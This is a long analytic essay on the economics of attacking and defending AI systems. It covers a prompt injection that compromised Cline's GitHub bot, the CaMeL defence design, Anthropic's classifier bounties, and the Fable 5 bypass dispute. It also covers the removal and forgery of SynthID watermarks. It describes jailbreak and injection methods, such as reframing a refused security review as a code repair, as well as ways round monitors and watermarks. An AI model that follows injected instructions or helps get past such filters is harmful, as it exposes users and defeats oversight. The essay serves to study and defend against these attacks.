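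The altered version installed OpenClaw, another AI agent, without asking the user. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads, which is only a rough guide to how many machines were affected. Cline stresses that OpenClaw is a legitimate program and that nobody took any user data, but the blog post quoted by LWN points out that OpenClaw has full access to the system it runs on.

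Cline's account explains how an injection could have exposed the credential but does not explicitly state that one did. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says that an unknown actor "reportedly" exploited the flaw. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* says more definitely that the attacker noticed Khan's public test of the flaw and used it before Khan had published anything. If so, the attacker did not have to do the hard part of the work, which was finding the flaw.

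The damage was small mainly because the attacker chose a harmless program. Someone with the same credential could have sent thousands of programmers software that stole their passwords, and Cline's safeguards would not have prevented it during those eight hours.

### What changed the payoff

An agent's permissions limit what an attacker can gain from it. Cline now compares its bot's set-up to letting every GitHub user run commands on the machine where the bot worked. The attacker's gain also depends on how capable the agent is. Google says that in the past, even compromised AI systems often failed to carry out the malicious action reliably. As agents become more reliable, they become more useful to attackers as well as to their owners.

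Small payments can be worth stealing if the attack scales. Zscaler's director of security research told SC Media that the scammers may have kept their prices between $1 and $5 to stay within the spending limits of typical agents. Suppose that visiting agents were spread evenly over Zscaler's 26 models and behaved as they did in its test. The average takings per visit would be

(4 ÷ 26) × $3 ≈ $0.46

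Real agents are spread unevenly, and most presumably have tighter controls than Zscaler's did. But a website costs about the same to run whether ten agents visit it or ten thousand, so the attacker could profit even at a much lower success rate.

Attackers' costs are also falling. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* found criminals advertising tools that put injections into emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages, at prices from about $150 a month. Ignoring other costs, 50 payments of $3 would cover a month's fee, and one $88,000 invoice would cover nearly 49 years. The tools are still experimental, and Proofpoint doubts that an agent would read the hidden text in one of the sample PDFs.

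Prompt injection attempts appear to be rising quickly. The security company Check Point recorded a roughly fivefold increase in detections between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed, SmarterArticles reports. Confirmed harm has been much rarer. Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email* (2026), published on 1 May, reported only a handful of confirmed victims. In August the security non-profit OWASP ranked prompt injection as the greatest risk to applications built on language models, for the third year running. Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, notes that it would not have made the top ten if OWASP had ranked risks by recorded incidents alone.

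OWASP attributes the gap to companies working hard to prevent injection, so that fewer successful attacks reach the public record. Proofpoint suspects that criminals have little incentive to change their methods while deceiving people still works well. Both could be true, but the evidence from the web fits Proofpoint's explanation better. If good defences were stopping determined attackers, we would expect to see skilled attempts that failed, but Google mostly found amateurs who had not even copied the published research. Email may be different, since phishers seem to be adapting to AI filters.

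Schulhoff's claim was a fair description when he made it. The attack on Cline makes it harder to maintain, although it is debatable whether 4,000 unwanted installations of a legitimate program count as "really damaging". His explanation has held up better, because the attack came through an agent that could run commands and followed instructions from strangers.

### Limiting what an agent can do

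Defences that rely on recognising an attack work only until an attacker finds wording that gets through. Developers can instead assume that an attacker will fool the model, and restrict what can happen next. OWASP recommends this approach, and Cline has moved towards it by promising that any future automation of this kind will be read-only and unable to run commands.

A simple version uses two models. Agentic CPA, a website on AI in accounting, describes a model with no tools that reads an emailed invoice and extracts the vendor, number, amount and due date. A second model, which can make payments, sees only those fields. This leaves an attacker very little room to pass instructions to the second model. But the attacker can still put false information in the fields, and the second model may pay a fraudulent invoice that looks normal.

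CaMeL deals with part of that problem by keeping track of where each piece of data came from. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). If Schulhoff's mail assistant used CaMeL, it would handle the request to forward operational emails roughly as follows:

1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program: fetch today's emails, ask whether each one is operational, look up the chief of staff's address in the contacts, and forward the emails that qualify.
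2. A "quarantined" model reads each email and answers the question in a fixed format, here yes or no. It has no tools, so an injection can make it answer wrongly but cannot make it send anything.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It labels every value with its source and with who may see it, and anything computed from that value inherits the label.
4. Before any action with consequences, the interpreter checks the labels against security policies written in code. One policy might allow mail to go only to addresses that the user typed or that come from the contacts. If an action breaks a policy, the interpreter blocks it or asks the user.

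The attacker's email cannot add a step to the program, because the privileged model wrote the program before anyone opened the email and never receives its contents. The email also cannot change the recipient, because the address comes from the contacts. However persuasive the injection is, the design guarantees that untrusted text cannot change the program's steps and that data goes only where the policies allow, provided that the interpreter has no bugs, the policies are correct and the user's request is honest.

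Under a suitable policy, CaMeL can let an assistant forward mail to the chief of staff without letting it forward mail to anyone else. Schulhoff at first described CaMeL as choosing broad permissions from the user's request, such as permission to read mail or to send it. If that were so, a request that needed both would leave the assistant free to leak data, and the forwarding example would defeat the defence. On 10 February 2026 he added a note calling his account a mischaracterisation and saying that this type of attack does not work against the original CaMeL.

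The guarantee does not cover every attack. An injection could still get the wrong email forwarded to the chief of staff, or make the quarantined model produce a false summary for the user. Some information may also leak through side channels, for example if an outsider can observe how many times the program repeats a step.

CaMeL also makes the agent somewhat less useful. On the AgentDojo benchmark, an agent with CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended one. PIGuard reduced task completion much more, though on a different model. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) as the undefended agent, and someone must write and maintain its policies. If the policies are too strict, users get constant approval requests and may start accepting them without reading.

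The hardest tasks for CaMeL are those whose plan depends on what the agent reads. A user who says "do whatever my accountant's email asks" gives the privileged model almost nothing to plan with, and also asks the agent to follow instructions in an email.

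## Filters on dangerous questions, attacked for pay

Limiting what an AI can do does not help when the answer itself is harmful, such as instructions for making a nerve agent. The developer has to recognise and block the question or the answer, but most published defences that depend on recognising an attack have failed.

Such filters also attract few serious attackers. Instructions for a chemical weapon are hard to sell, and the few people who want to use them have strong reason to hide how they got them. A developer could wait years for real attacks and learn very little. Anthropic instead offered money to people who could break its filters. A prize raises the attacker's expected gain in Herley's inequality without anyone having to do harm.

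### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Anthropic calls its filters Constitutional Classifiers because their training starts from a "constitution", a list of rules in plain English about what the model may and may not produce. For example, the rules allow recipes for mustard but forbid recipes for mustard gas. The permitted categories matter as much as the forbidden ones because a classifier trained only on forbidden chemistry would tend to refuse most chemistry.

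Anthropic turns the rules into filters in five steps:

1. A language model with no training in refusing requests writes questions for each category, harmless and harmful, and then answers them.
2. Anthropic multiplies these examples by translating them, rewording them and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. A language model invents further attacks from descriptions of known techniques.
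4. Anthropic adds harmless questions from an outside contractor, so that the filters also learn what ordinary requests look like.
5. Anthropic trains two language models on the labelled examples, one to judge what the user writes and one to judge what the chatbot writes back.

When a new threat appears, the company can change the rules and generate fresh data, which is quicker than collecting real attacks. But the filters learn mainly from attacks that somebody has already described or that a language model can invent, so a new kind of attack may get through.

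The output filter has the harder job, because chatbots display their answers as they write them. A filter that waited for the complete answer would leave the user looking at a blank screen. Anthropic therefore trains it to predict, after every token, whether the whole answer will turn out to be harmful. Training minimises this quantity:

L = λ · L_NTP + Σ BCE(y, p(y = 1 | t₁…t_k)), summed over k = 1 to T

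Here t₁ to t_T are the tokens of the answer, and y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. p(y = 1 | t₁…t_k) is the filter's estimate, after k tokens, of the probability that y is 1. BCE is binary cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the true value of y. L_NTP is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly, and Anthropic includes it, with weight λ, to discourage the filter from fitting its examples too closely. The sum runs over every k, so training penalizes wrong estimates early in an answer as well as late. The system cuts the answer off as soon as the estimate passes a threshold, but by then the user has been shown the earlier words.

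### The bounty of 2024

The prototype of this system was the filter that 183 people failed to break in 2024. Anthropic had invited 405 people, including experienced red-teamers, and tied pay to how many of the ten questions they got answered. The figure of 3,000 hours is conservative, since Anthropic's central estimate, based on usage logs and adjusted with participants' own reports, was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

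The finding that nobody achieved a universal jailbreak depends on how Anthropic defined one. Each of the ten answers had to contain at least half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. The bar is high because an amateur who wants to make a weapon needs detailed help with many steps and can't tell a correct instruction from a wrong one, so a single leaked fact is of little use. When Anthropic applied a stricter test, requiring about as much detail as an unrestricted model gives, nobody got more than six of the ten answers. Participants therefore did extract some harmful information, even though none of them achieved a universal jailbreak.

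One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak. Anthropic found that the filter had correctly flagged the answers, but a mistake in the surrounding software let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after each flag. Anthropic did not count this as a break. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure the classifier, but a real attacker would still have had the information.

Anthropic then built a version practical enough for everyday use and tested it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts. Of these, 4.4% succeeded, compared with 86% against the same model without the filters. The new version refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and needed 23.7% more computing than the unprotected model. The test was close to static, although some of the attacks were written with classifiers in mind.

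### The public challenge of February 2025

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a Claude 3.5 Sonnet model protected by an updated version of its filters. The challenge had eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 339 people took part, spending about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. All 339 passed the first level, presumably because Anthropic counted only people who passed it.

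Anthropic offered no prize at first. On the third day it offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Nobody passed every level in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak. It called another entrant's technique borderline, because the technique needed substantial changes for some questions and worked on the last one only when the attacker supplied parts of the answer. The other two got detailed answers to all eight questions, but their techniques were not general enough to qualify. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000, or about $15 per hour of work by all participants.

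The filter and the questions changed along with the attackers, so the results don't by themselves show that an open crowd is better than invited experts at getting past such a filter. The version in the challenge refused far fewer harmless requests than the prototype, and some of the prototype's strength may have come from refusing so much. The challenge's questions covered only chemical weapons.

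Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. (The grader was a Claude model, and it refused to mark about 1% of the submissions.) Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, when in ordinary use it could have repaired them. However, a real attacker would not be limited to seven days.

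### The second generation

Anthropic then paid people to attack its first-generation design again. In 695,000 queries, they found 13 attacks that Anthropic classed as high-risk, meaning that each got answers to more than five of the eight questions, at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions, and the attackers reported spending an average of 27 hours to find each of these. This average can't be compared with the first bounty's 3,000 hours, which include the time of everyone who failed.

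One weakness was that the output filter read answers without the questions, and an answer can look innocent on its own. Anthropic therefore built an "exchange" classifier that reads both together, which was harder to beat but needed 50% more computing. To reduce the computing, Anthropic added a first filter that needs less of it and passes only suspicious exchanges to the classifier.

In the final version, which Anthropic published in January 2026, the cheap filter is a linear probe. This is a simple formula that takes the numbers the chatbot computes internally while writing and turns them into a score for harm. Since the chatbot produces those numbers anyway, the probe costs almost nothing. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system then decides on a weighted average of the two scores:

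z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

Anthropic also had to correct a side effect of its earlier training method. Suppose that two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph, and that only one of them goes on to describe a weapon. Under the first formula, training pulls the estimate for that paragraph towards 1 in one case and towards 0 in the other, so the filter learns to regard a harmless paragraph as an even bet. The probe's training instead gives the penalty at each token t a weight:

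w_t = e^(z_t/τ) / Σ e^(z_s/τ), summed over all positions s

Here z_t is the probe's score averaged over 16 tokens, and τ controls how sharply the weights differ. Tokens that the probe scores as harmless get a weight near zero, so low scores before evidence of harm appears add little penalty. A confident false alarm gets a large weight, as it should, because a single false alarm blocks the rest of the answer.

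The table sets out the results in order.

| Filter | Model protected | Effort by paid or prize-seeking attackers | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | over 3,000 hours | 0 |
| Updated version, February 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 3,700 hours | 1 |
| First-generation design, attacked again | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 queries | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 queries | 1 |
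| Two-stage version | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 queries | 0 |
| Final version, January 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,736 hours, 198,000 queries | 0 |

The conditions varied across the six runs. Attackers had to get the model to answer ten questions in the first bounty and eight in the public challenge. Anthropic changed the questions and payments again for the two-stage version. The protected models also differed, though Anthropic argues that this matters little because the whole system's strength depends mostly on the classifier.

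Summaries of the tests tend to blur these differences. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* mentions one earlier bounty in which people found one universal jailbreak, but this seems to merge the 2024 bounty with the public challenge. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says Anthropic's method first achieved zero universal jailbreaks in January 2026, but the prototype had done so a year earlier.

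The evidence that the final version is stronger is also thinner than the headline suggests. Its attackers found one high-risk attack in 198,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the first-generation design. If the final version were no better, 198,000 queries would have turned up about 3.7 such attacks on average. Treating the finds as independent, the chance of one or none would be

e^(−3.7) × (1 + 3.7) ≈ 0.12

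A system with no improvement would produce a result this good about one time in eight, so the bounty alone is weak evidence that the new system is stronger. The design changes make a real improvement plausible, and the new system is certainly cheaper, adding about 1% to the cost of running the model.

More troubling, according to a footnote in Anthropic's paper, experts working outside the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, with substantial effort and automated tools, though no participant in the bounty did. A bounty attracts people who are free to enter it and find the prize worth their time, so a system can have a clean record in one even if better-equipped attackers can break it. The final version's clean record comes from the same kind of bounty.

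In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated attack had found universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers for about $330. The attack had taken months to develop, needed some 660,000 queries and set off a great many flags. A filter that judges each exchange separately makes no further use of those flags after blocking the exchange, but an operator who counts flags per account would notice the attacker long before the attack succeeded. The institute recommends this kind of monitoring. It used accounts that were exempt from bans, and says that an ordinary account would probably have lost access. The protection would then come from the operator monitoring accounts over time, which an attacker could try to avoid by spreading the queries over many accounts.

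### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), they are the same underlying model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend important software. It released Fable 5 to the public with added filters on subjects including cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a filter triggers in Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the app tells the user. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that this happens in under 5% of sessions.

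Questions about cybersecurity are harder to filter than questions about chemical weapons. Few people have a legitimate need to make a nerve agent, but programmers look for flaws in their own code every day, and attackers look for the same flaws. The filter therefore has to block some requests that resemble ordinary work.

Anthropic reported that before the launch, its own staff, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private firms had spent thousands of hours red teaming and found no universal jailbreak. The system card described breaking the cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". CNAS, citing the same card, reports that the UK institute had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Both accounts can be true if that jailbreak was not broad enough to count as universal, but they give very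 different impressions of how well the filters held.

Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, trace the suspension to Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. While testing Fable 5 in its first days, Amazon's researchers found a way to get security information past the filters. Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also contacted the administration, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Why Amazon acted against a company it partly owns remains unclear.

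On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get approval before giving any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States. US export rules treat showing a controlled technology to a foreigner in California much like shipping it abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and the order also covered its own foreign employees. By about 10 p.m., the company had switched off both models for everyone. The US government had never before restricted a frontier model in this way.

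### Competing accounts of the bypass

Anthropic objected the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that the technique was narrow and had revealed only a few minor, already public software flaws, which other available models could find without any bypass. Anthropic argued that applying this standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

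On 30 June, Anthropic gave more detail in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which says that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws described in Amazon's report. It also mentions, as the first statement did not, that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tried the same task on eight less capable models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight could do it.

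Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told *The Atlantic* that Anthropic was not paying her (Willison, 2026). In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used code with known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but did repair it. The researchers then manually turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work and "not a guardrail bypass", and thinks nobody could block it without making the model worse at fixing bugs.

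Dozens of security professionals agreed with her that the controls were a mistake. In an open letter reported in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, they wrote that models of this class are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "are not uniquely good". Most of the signatories had not seen Amazon's report. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had seen it.

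She argues persuasively that the behaviour helps defenders, but less persuasively about whether the filter failed. Fable 5 refused a request and then did much of the same work when the researchers asked for it differently, which is what most people mean by a jailbreak. Repairs can also help attackers, and Anthropic itself notes that people can sometimes build an exploit by studying a security patch. It also lists exploit development among the things Fable 5's filters should block, which is hard to reconcile with its description of Amazon's finding as routine defensive work. Perhaps a demonstration that every weaker model can produce does not count, but the list includes no such exception.

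### The government's reasons

Anthropic said the directive did not explain the security concern in any detail, so the public record of the government's reasons consists mostly of officials' remarks to reporters and posts by David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had reported a jailbreak, that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Fortune (2026) reported that senior officials called the export controls a last resort.

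The two sides also disagree about the hours before the order. An official told Axios that the administration had spent much of Friday morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and provided no details of the threat.

Anthropic's argument that weaker models could do the same did little to persuade officials. They felt that they had "proof", according to a Politico report summarised by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. One official told Axios that the administration did not see other models as national security threats because none reached the level of Mythos. On this view, the particular flaws in Amazon's report hardly mattered, because the filters were all that separated the public from the most capable hacking model available, and somebody had got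 past them within days.

Other motives may have played a part. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this when they discussed the bypass and the controls. Herrera and Nolan relay a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 was released. The same report says Anthropic had damaged trust by adding about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved for access to Mythos. If the report is right, some officials already wanted controls, and the bypass was partly an occasion to impose them. Sacks denied that the administration was acting on an earlier dispute with Anthropic over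 military contracts.

### No shared standard for a broken safeguard

Much of the quarrel arose because there was no agreed definition of "broken". Anthropic sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that dangerous ones are less likely to get through. It calls these extra blocked requests the safety margin, and says that it made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. An attacker who gets one of these requests through has technically beaten the filter but, on Anthropic's account, has gained nothing dangerous. Anthropic had made the same argument a few days earlier about another hacker's claimed jailbreak, telling SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak must give meaningful help with a high-risk activity.

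Anthropic asked what this bypass had given the attacker, and tested that by trying the same tasks on other models. The administration seems to have asked a different question, whether the filters could be relied on to hold back Mythos. Even a harmless bypass is some evidence that they could not. How much evidence depends on whether getting through the margin makes it easier to find a way to the dangerous capabilities, and neither side has published anything that settles this. Anthropic reports that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the filters from before and after the incident and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The center is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the directive.

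The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome "a fragile truce". Anthropic had meanwhile trained the classifier that now stops nearly every use of Amazon's technique. It also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests, which Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* calls "friendly fire". Anthropic had thus blocked a behaviour it still regarded as harmless to meet an unwritten standard.

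### A draft scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic conceded that the industry had no common way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. In early July Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it had been working on with its Glasswing partners. Amazon is one of the companies involved. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four points:

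- capability gain, or how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have
- breadth, or how many different targets and kinds of attack it works on
- ease of weaponisation, or how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique

The four scores together give a provisional level, which the assessor may raise but not lower. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy it is.

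Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have scored high. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

If Anthropic's tests are right, the flaws Amazon reported give attackers nothing they couldn't already get from other models, and the finding would presumably be rated CJS-0. That rating would settle the dispute in Anthropic's favour, but only because the scale measures what Anthropic thought was important. The score covers only what the filter has already let through, so it is of little help to an official who worries about what the filter might let through next.

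Measuring against other available models also means that when a competitor releases a capable model with weak filters, the baseline rises and jailbreaks of everyone else's models count as less severe, even though no one has fixed anything. This accurately measures the extra harm from one jailbreak, but developers get no credit for holding out longer than the rest.

CNAS had proposed a different set of criteria a few days before the controls ended. Like Anthropic's draft, it covers how widely a jailbreak works, how dangerous the results are and how many people could obtain it. Instead of ease of weaponisation it uses depth, meaning whether the technique works only for a single answer or also through a long conversation or agent task. The larger difference is that CNAS wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak, try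 it on other companies' models and judge its severity, while under Anthropic's draft a developer could score attacks on its own product. Anthropic asked for comments on the draft, and the partners do not appear to have published an agreed version since.

Anthropic also opened a channel through which anyone can report a cybersecurity jailbreak of Fable 5. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* finds it more open than usual, because researchers don't have to sign a confidentiality agreement and may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Most other developers exclude jailbreaks from such programmes. Because Anthropic's channel pays nothing, it may suit researchers who want recognition and companies like Amazon that test the models for their own reasons, but it does less to attract attackers like those who joined the public challenge after Anthropic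 offered $30,000 in prizes.

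## Invisible watermarks in AI-generated images

Anthropic could give every user of Fable 5 a new filter as soon as the model returned. An image watermark is harder to repair, because the company that made the picture can't put a stronger mark in copies other people have already saved.

The best-known image watermark is SynthID, which Google announced in August 2023. It alters pixels in a pattern that people don't notice but a matching detector can find. By October 2026 more than 180 billion images and videos carried it, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026). The detector finds nothing in a fake from a generator that doesn't use SynthID, or in a marked picture if someone has removed the watermark.

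### How SynthID marks a picture

Some watermarks are part of the generator itself. Google instead adds SynthID after the generator has finished, so that one system can mark the output of every image model it makes. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe two neural networks that learn together:

1. The encoder f takes a picture x and returns a nearly identical picture f(x) that contains the mark.
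2. The training software applies a random edit τ, such as a crop, a rotation or heavy compression. It edits unmarked pictures in the same way.
3. The detector g examines each edited picture and decides whether it contains the mark.
4. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the detector's errors. The encoder learns patterns that survive editing, and the detector learns to find them.

In symbols, training looks for the f and g that minimise

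E[ ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1) ], subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here E is the average over pictures and edits, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer, with +1 meaning "marked" and −1 meaning "unmarked". The function d measures how different two pictures look to a person, and ε is the largest difference Google will accept.

A larger ε would make the mark easier to detect, but people would begin to see it. Google relies mainly on human judges to set this limit, because automatic measures of image quality miss flaws that people find obvious. During development, team members compared marked and unmarked versions side by side, with the aim that they would do little better than chance at telling them apart. The mark can also carry a short message, which is 136 bits long in SynthID-O, the version for partner companies. Google can use such messages to tell its customers apart.

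### Ordinary edits and deliberate removal

Because training averages over random edits, the mark survives most edits that aren't meant to remove it. Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O on 10,000 photographs with 30 kinds of edit. The detector found 99.98% of the marks, with a threshold set to flag about 0.1% of unmarked pictures by mistake. With every edit at its most severe setting, it found 99.72%, while the next best system found 83.37%.

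Google labels the second result "worst", but this refers only to the strongest settings on a fixed list of ordinary edits. An attacker will look for any change that makes the detector fail, whether or not it is on the list. To train against such an attacker, Google would have to replace the average over edits with the maximum over every change that leaves the picture usable. Gowal and colleagues call this problem largely unsolved, and the main text of their paper gives no success rates for deliberate attacks.

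Making the mark invisible also helps the attacker, because it guarantees that at least one unmarked picture, the original, looks almost the same as the marked one. The attacker doesn't have to recover the original, since any similar picture in which the detector finds no mark will do. *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, by Xuandong Zhao and colleagues (2024), uses this idea to prove that marks that make small changes to pixels can be removed. Attackers may also tolerate slight blurring or odd details that Google could not accept in its products.

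In its threat model, Google expects attackers to have two main aims. Some will try to remove the watermark so that an AI-generated picture passes as something else, and others will try to forge it by adding it to a picture that Google's models didn't make. The difficulty of either attack depends on what the attacker has. A copy of the detector makes removal particularly easy, and pairs of pictures with and without the watermark also make it easier, though to a lesser degree.

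To prevent removal, Google trains the networks on some known attacks and can limit how often people query the detector. It counters forgery by making the pattern depend on the picture, so a mark copied from one image should fail on another. It has also explored keeping a compact record of each image it generates, so that a forged mark would have no matching record, but storage costs and false matches grow with the database.

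Gowal and colleagues say that perfect security is impossible. They mainly aim to make attacks too expensive to run at scale for someone who has no copy of the networks. This uses Herley's attacker cost as a design target, and it works better against spammers who need thousands of images without watermarks than against a propagandist who needs only one and isn't trying to make a profit.

### Attempts to remove SynthID

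Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo presented an attack called UnMarker at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2025. They designed it to work on any invisible image watermark without access to the detector. By their account, it cut SynthID's detection rate to about 21%.

In April 2026 a hobbyist published a project and claimed to have reverse-engineered Google's SynthID watermark. A Google spokesperson rejected the claim, telling The Verge that it was "incorrect to say this tool can systematically remove SynthID watermarks". The Verge's reporter had not tried the tool, but doubted that unskilled people could yet download one that would add or remove the watermark. The article, which techyes' *Google synthid ai watermarking system reverse engineered* reproduces, also quotes a modest description of SynthID's purpose, which is to "raise the cost of misuse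 high enough that most people don't bother".

The most complete success on record comes from one of the smallest tests. *MARKNULL* (Cao, Li and colleagues, August 2026) describes an attack that requires no knowledge of the watermark and no queries to its detector. The researchers ran it on 20 images generated with Google's Imagen 3, then asked Gemini to check for the watermark. Gemini found it in none of the 20, and a faster version of the attack did equally well.

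Cao and colleagues call their work the "first study" of how well a commercial watermark for AI images resists removal. UnMarker, which they cite and rerun, came out a year earlier.

They reran seven older attacks, and six of them, including UnMarker, removed the mark from every picture. The seventh failed on every picture. It belongs to a simple family of attacks that Google says it specifically trained SynthID to resist, so the mark survived only the attack its designers had prepared for. Gemini still recognised all 20 pictures after that attack, so its failure to detect the mark after the other six wasn't simply because it was bad at finding marks.

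Twenty successes out of 20 are compatible with a true success rate as low as 86%, at the usual 95% confidence level. They are hard to reconcile with UnMarker's own figure. If UnMarker really removed the mark 79% of the time, the chance of 20 successes in a row would be

0.79^20 ≈ 0.009

or about one in 110. The two teams probably faced different versions of SynthID, or used different pictures or settings. Google has also released newer image models since Imagen 3, and neither result shows how well the marks on their pictures would hold.

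The larger change since 2025 is the lower cost of an attack. On the same data-centre processor, UnMarker took more than 700 seconds per image, while the faster version of MarkNull took half a second. If such a processor rents for $2 an hour, an assumed price, UnMarker costs about 39 cents per image and the faster attack about 0.03 cents. The earlier break-even example valued a clean picture at five cents, so only the faster attack could make money. Cao and colleagues have published their code and trained model, which also spares attackers most of the upfront cost. They wrote that they would disclose their findings to Google.

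*Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that current removal tools consistently leave a detectable signal, even when they remove the watermark. Someone passing off a fake political photograph needs deniability, which a picture with signs of watermark removal doesn't provide. Cao and colleagues built a detector for their own attacks and got promising results, but it could not reliably distinguish untouched pictures from those cleaned by the faster version of the attack.

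### Forged marks

A forged watermark can make a genuine photograph look AI-generated. A politician photographed taking a bribe could use one to discredit the photo, particularly if the public had learned to trust the detector. Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, writes that a SynthID mark "almost guarantees" that a file is AI-generated, but this is true only as long as forgery is rare.

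*Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (Souček, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that forges a watermark using a single marked image and no access to the detector. Training the model behind the attack took 60 hours on eight graphics processors, but an attacker needs to do this only once. The researchers, from Meta and ETH Zurich, tested the attack on four watermarks, including Meta's own Video Seal, and report that it forges them effectively.

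SynthID was not among the four. Souček and colleagues note that many watermarks vary only slightly from one picture to the next because their training doesn't force them to vary more. Google says it trains SynthID specifically to stop a mark from transferring between pictures. It isn't publicly known whether that is enough against this kind of attack, since the main text of Google's paper doesn't give forgery rates either.

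### More reasons to attack

For most of SynthID's history, a forger who wanted an unmarked picture could use a different generator. Forgers still can, because they can download capable image models and run them without a watermark. This easier route probably explains why the best-documented attacks on SynthID came from academics and a hobbyist. Attackers also had easier routes than the unexploited software flaws that Allodi and colleagues studied.

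Good image generators that don't add a SynthID watermark are becoming rarer. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that it would add SynthID to its images, as The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* reports. It now marks images from ChatGPT, its coding agent Codex and its API. Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao also use SynthID, and Simons reports that Apple's marks will soon be detectable. As more large companies adopt SynthID, a working removal tool becomes more valuable.

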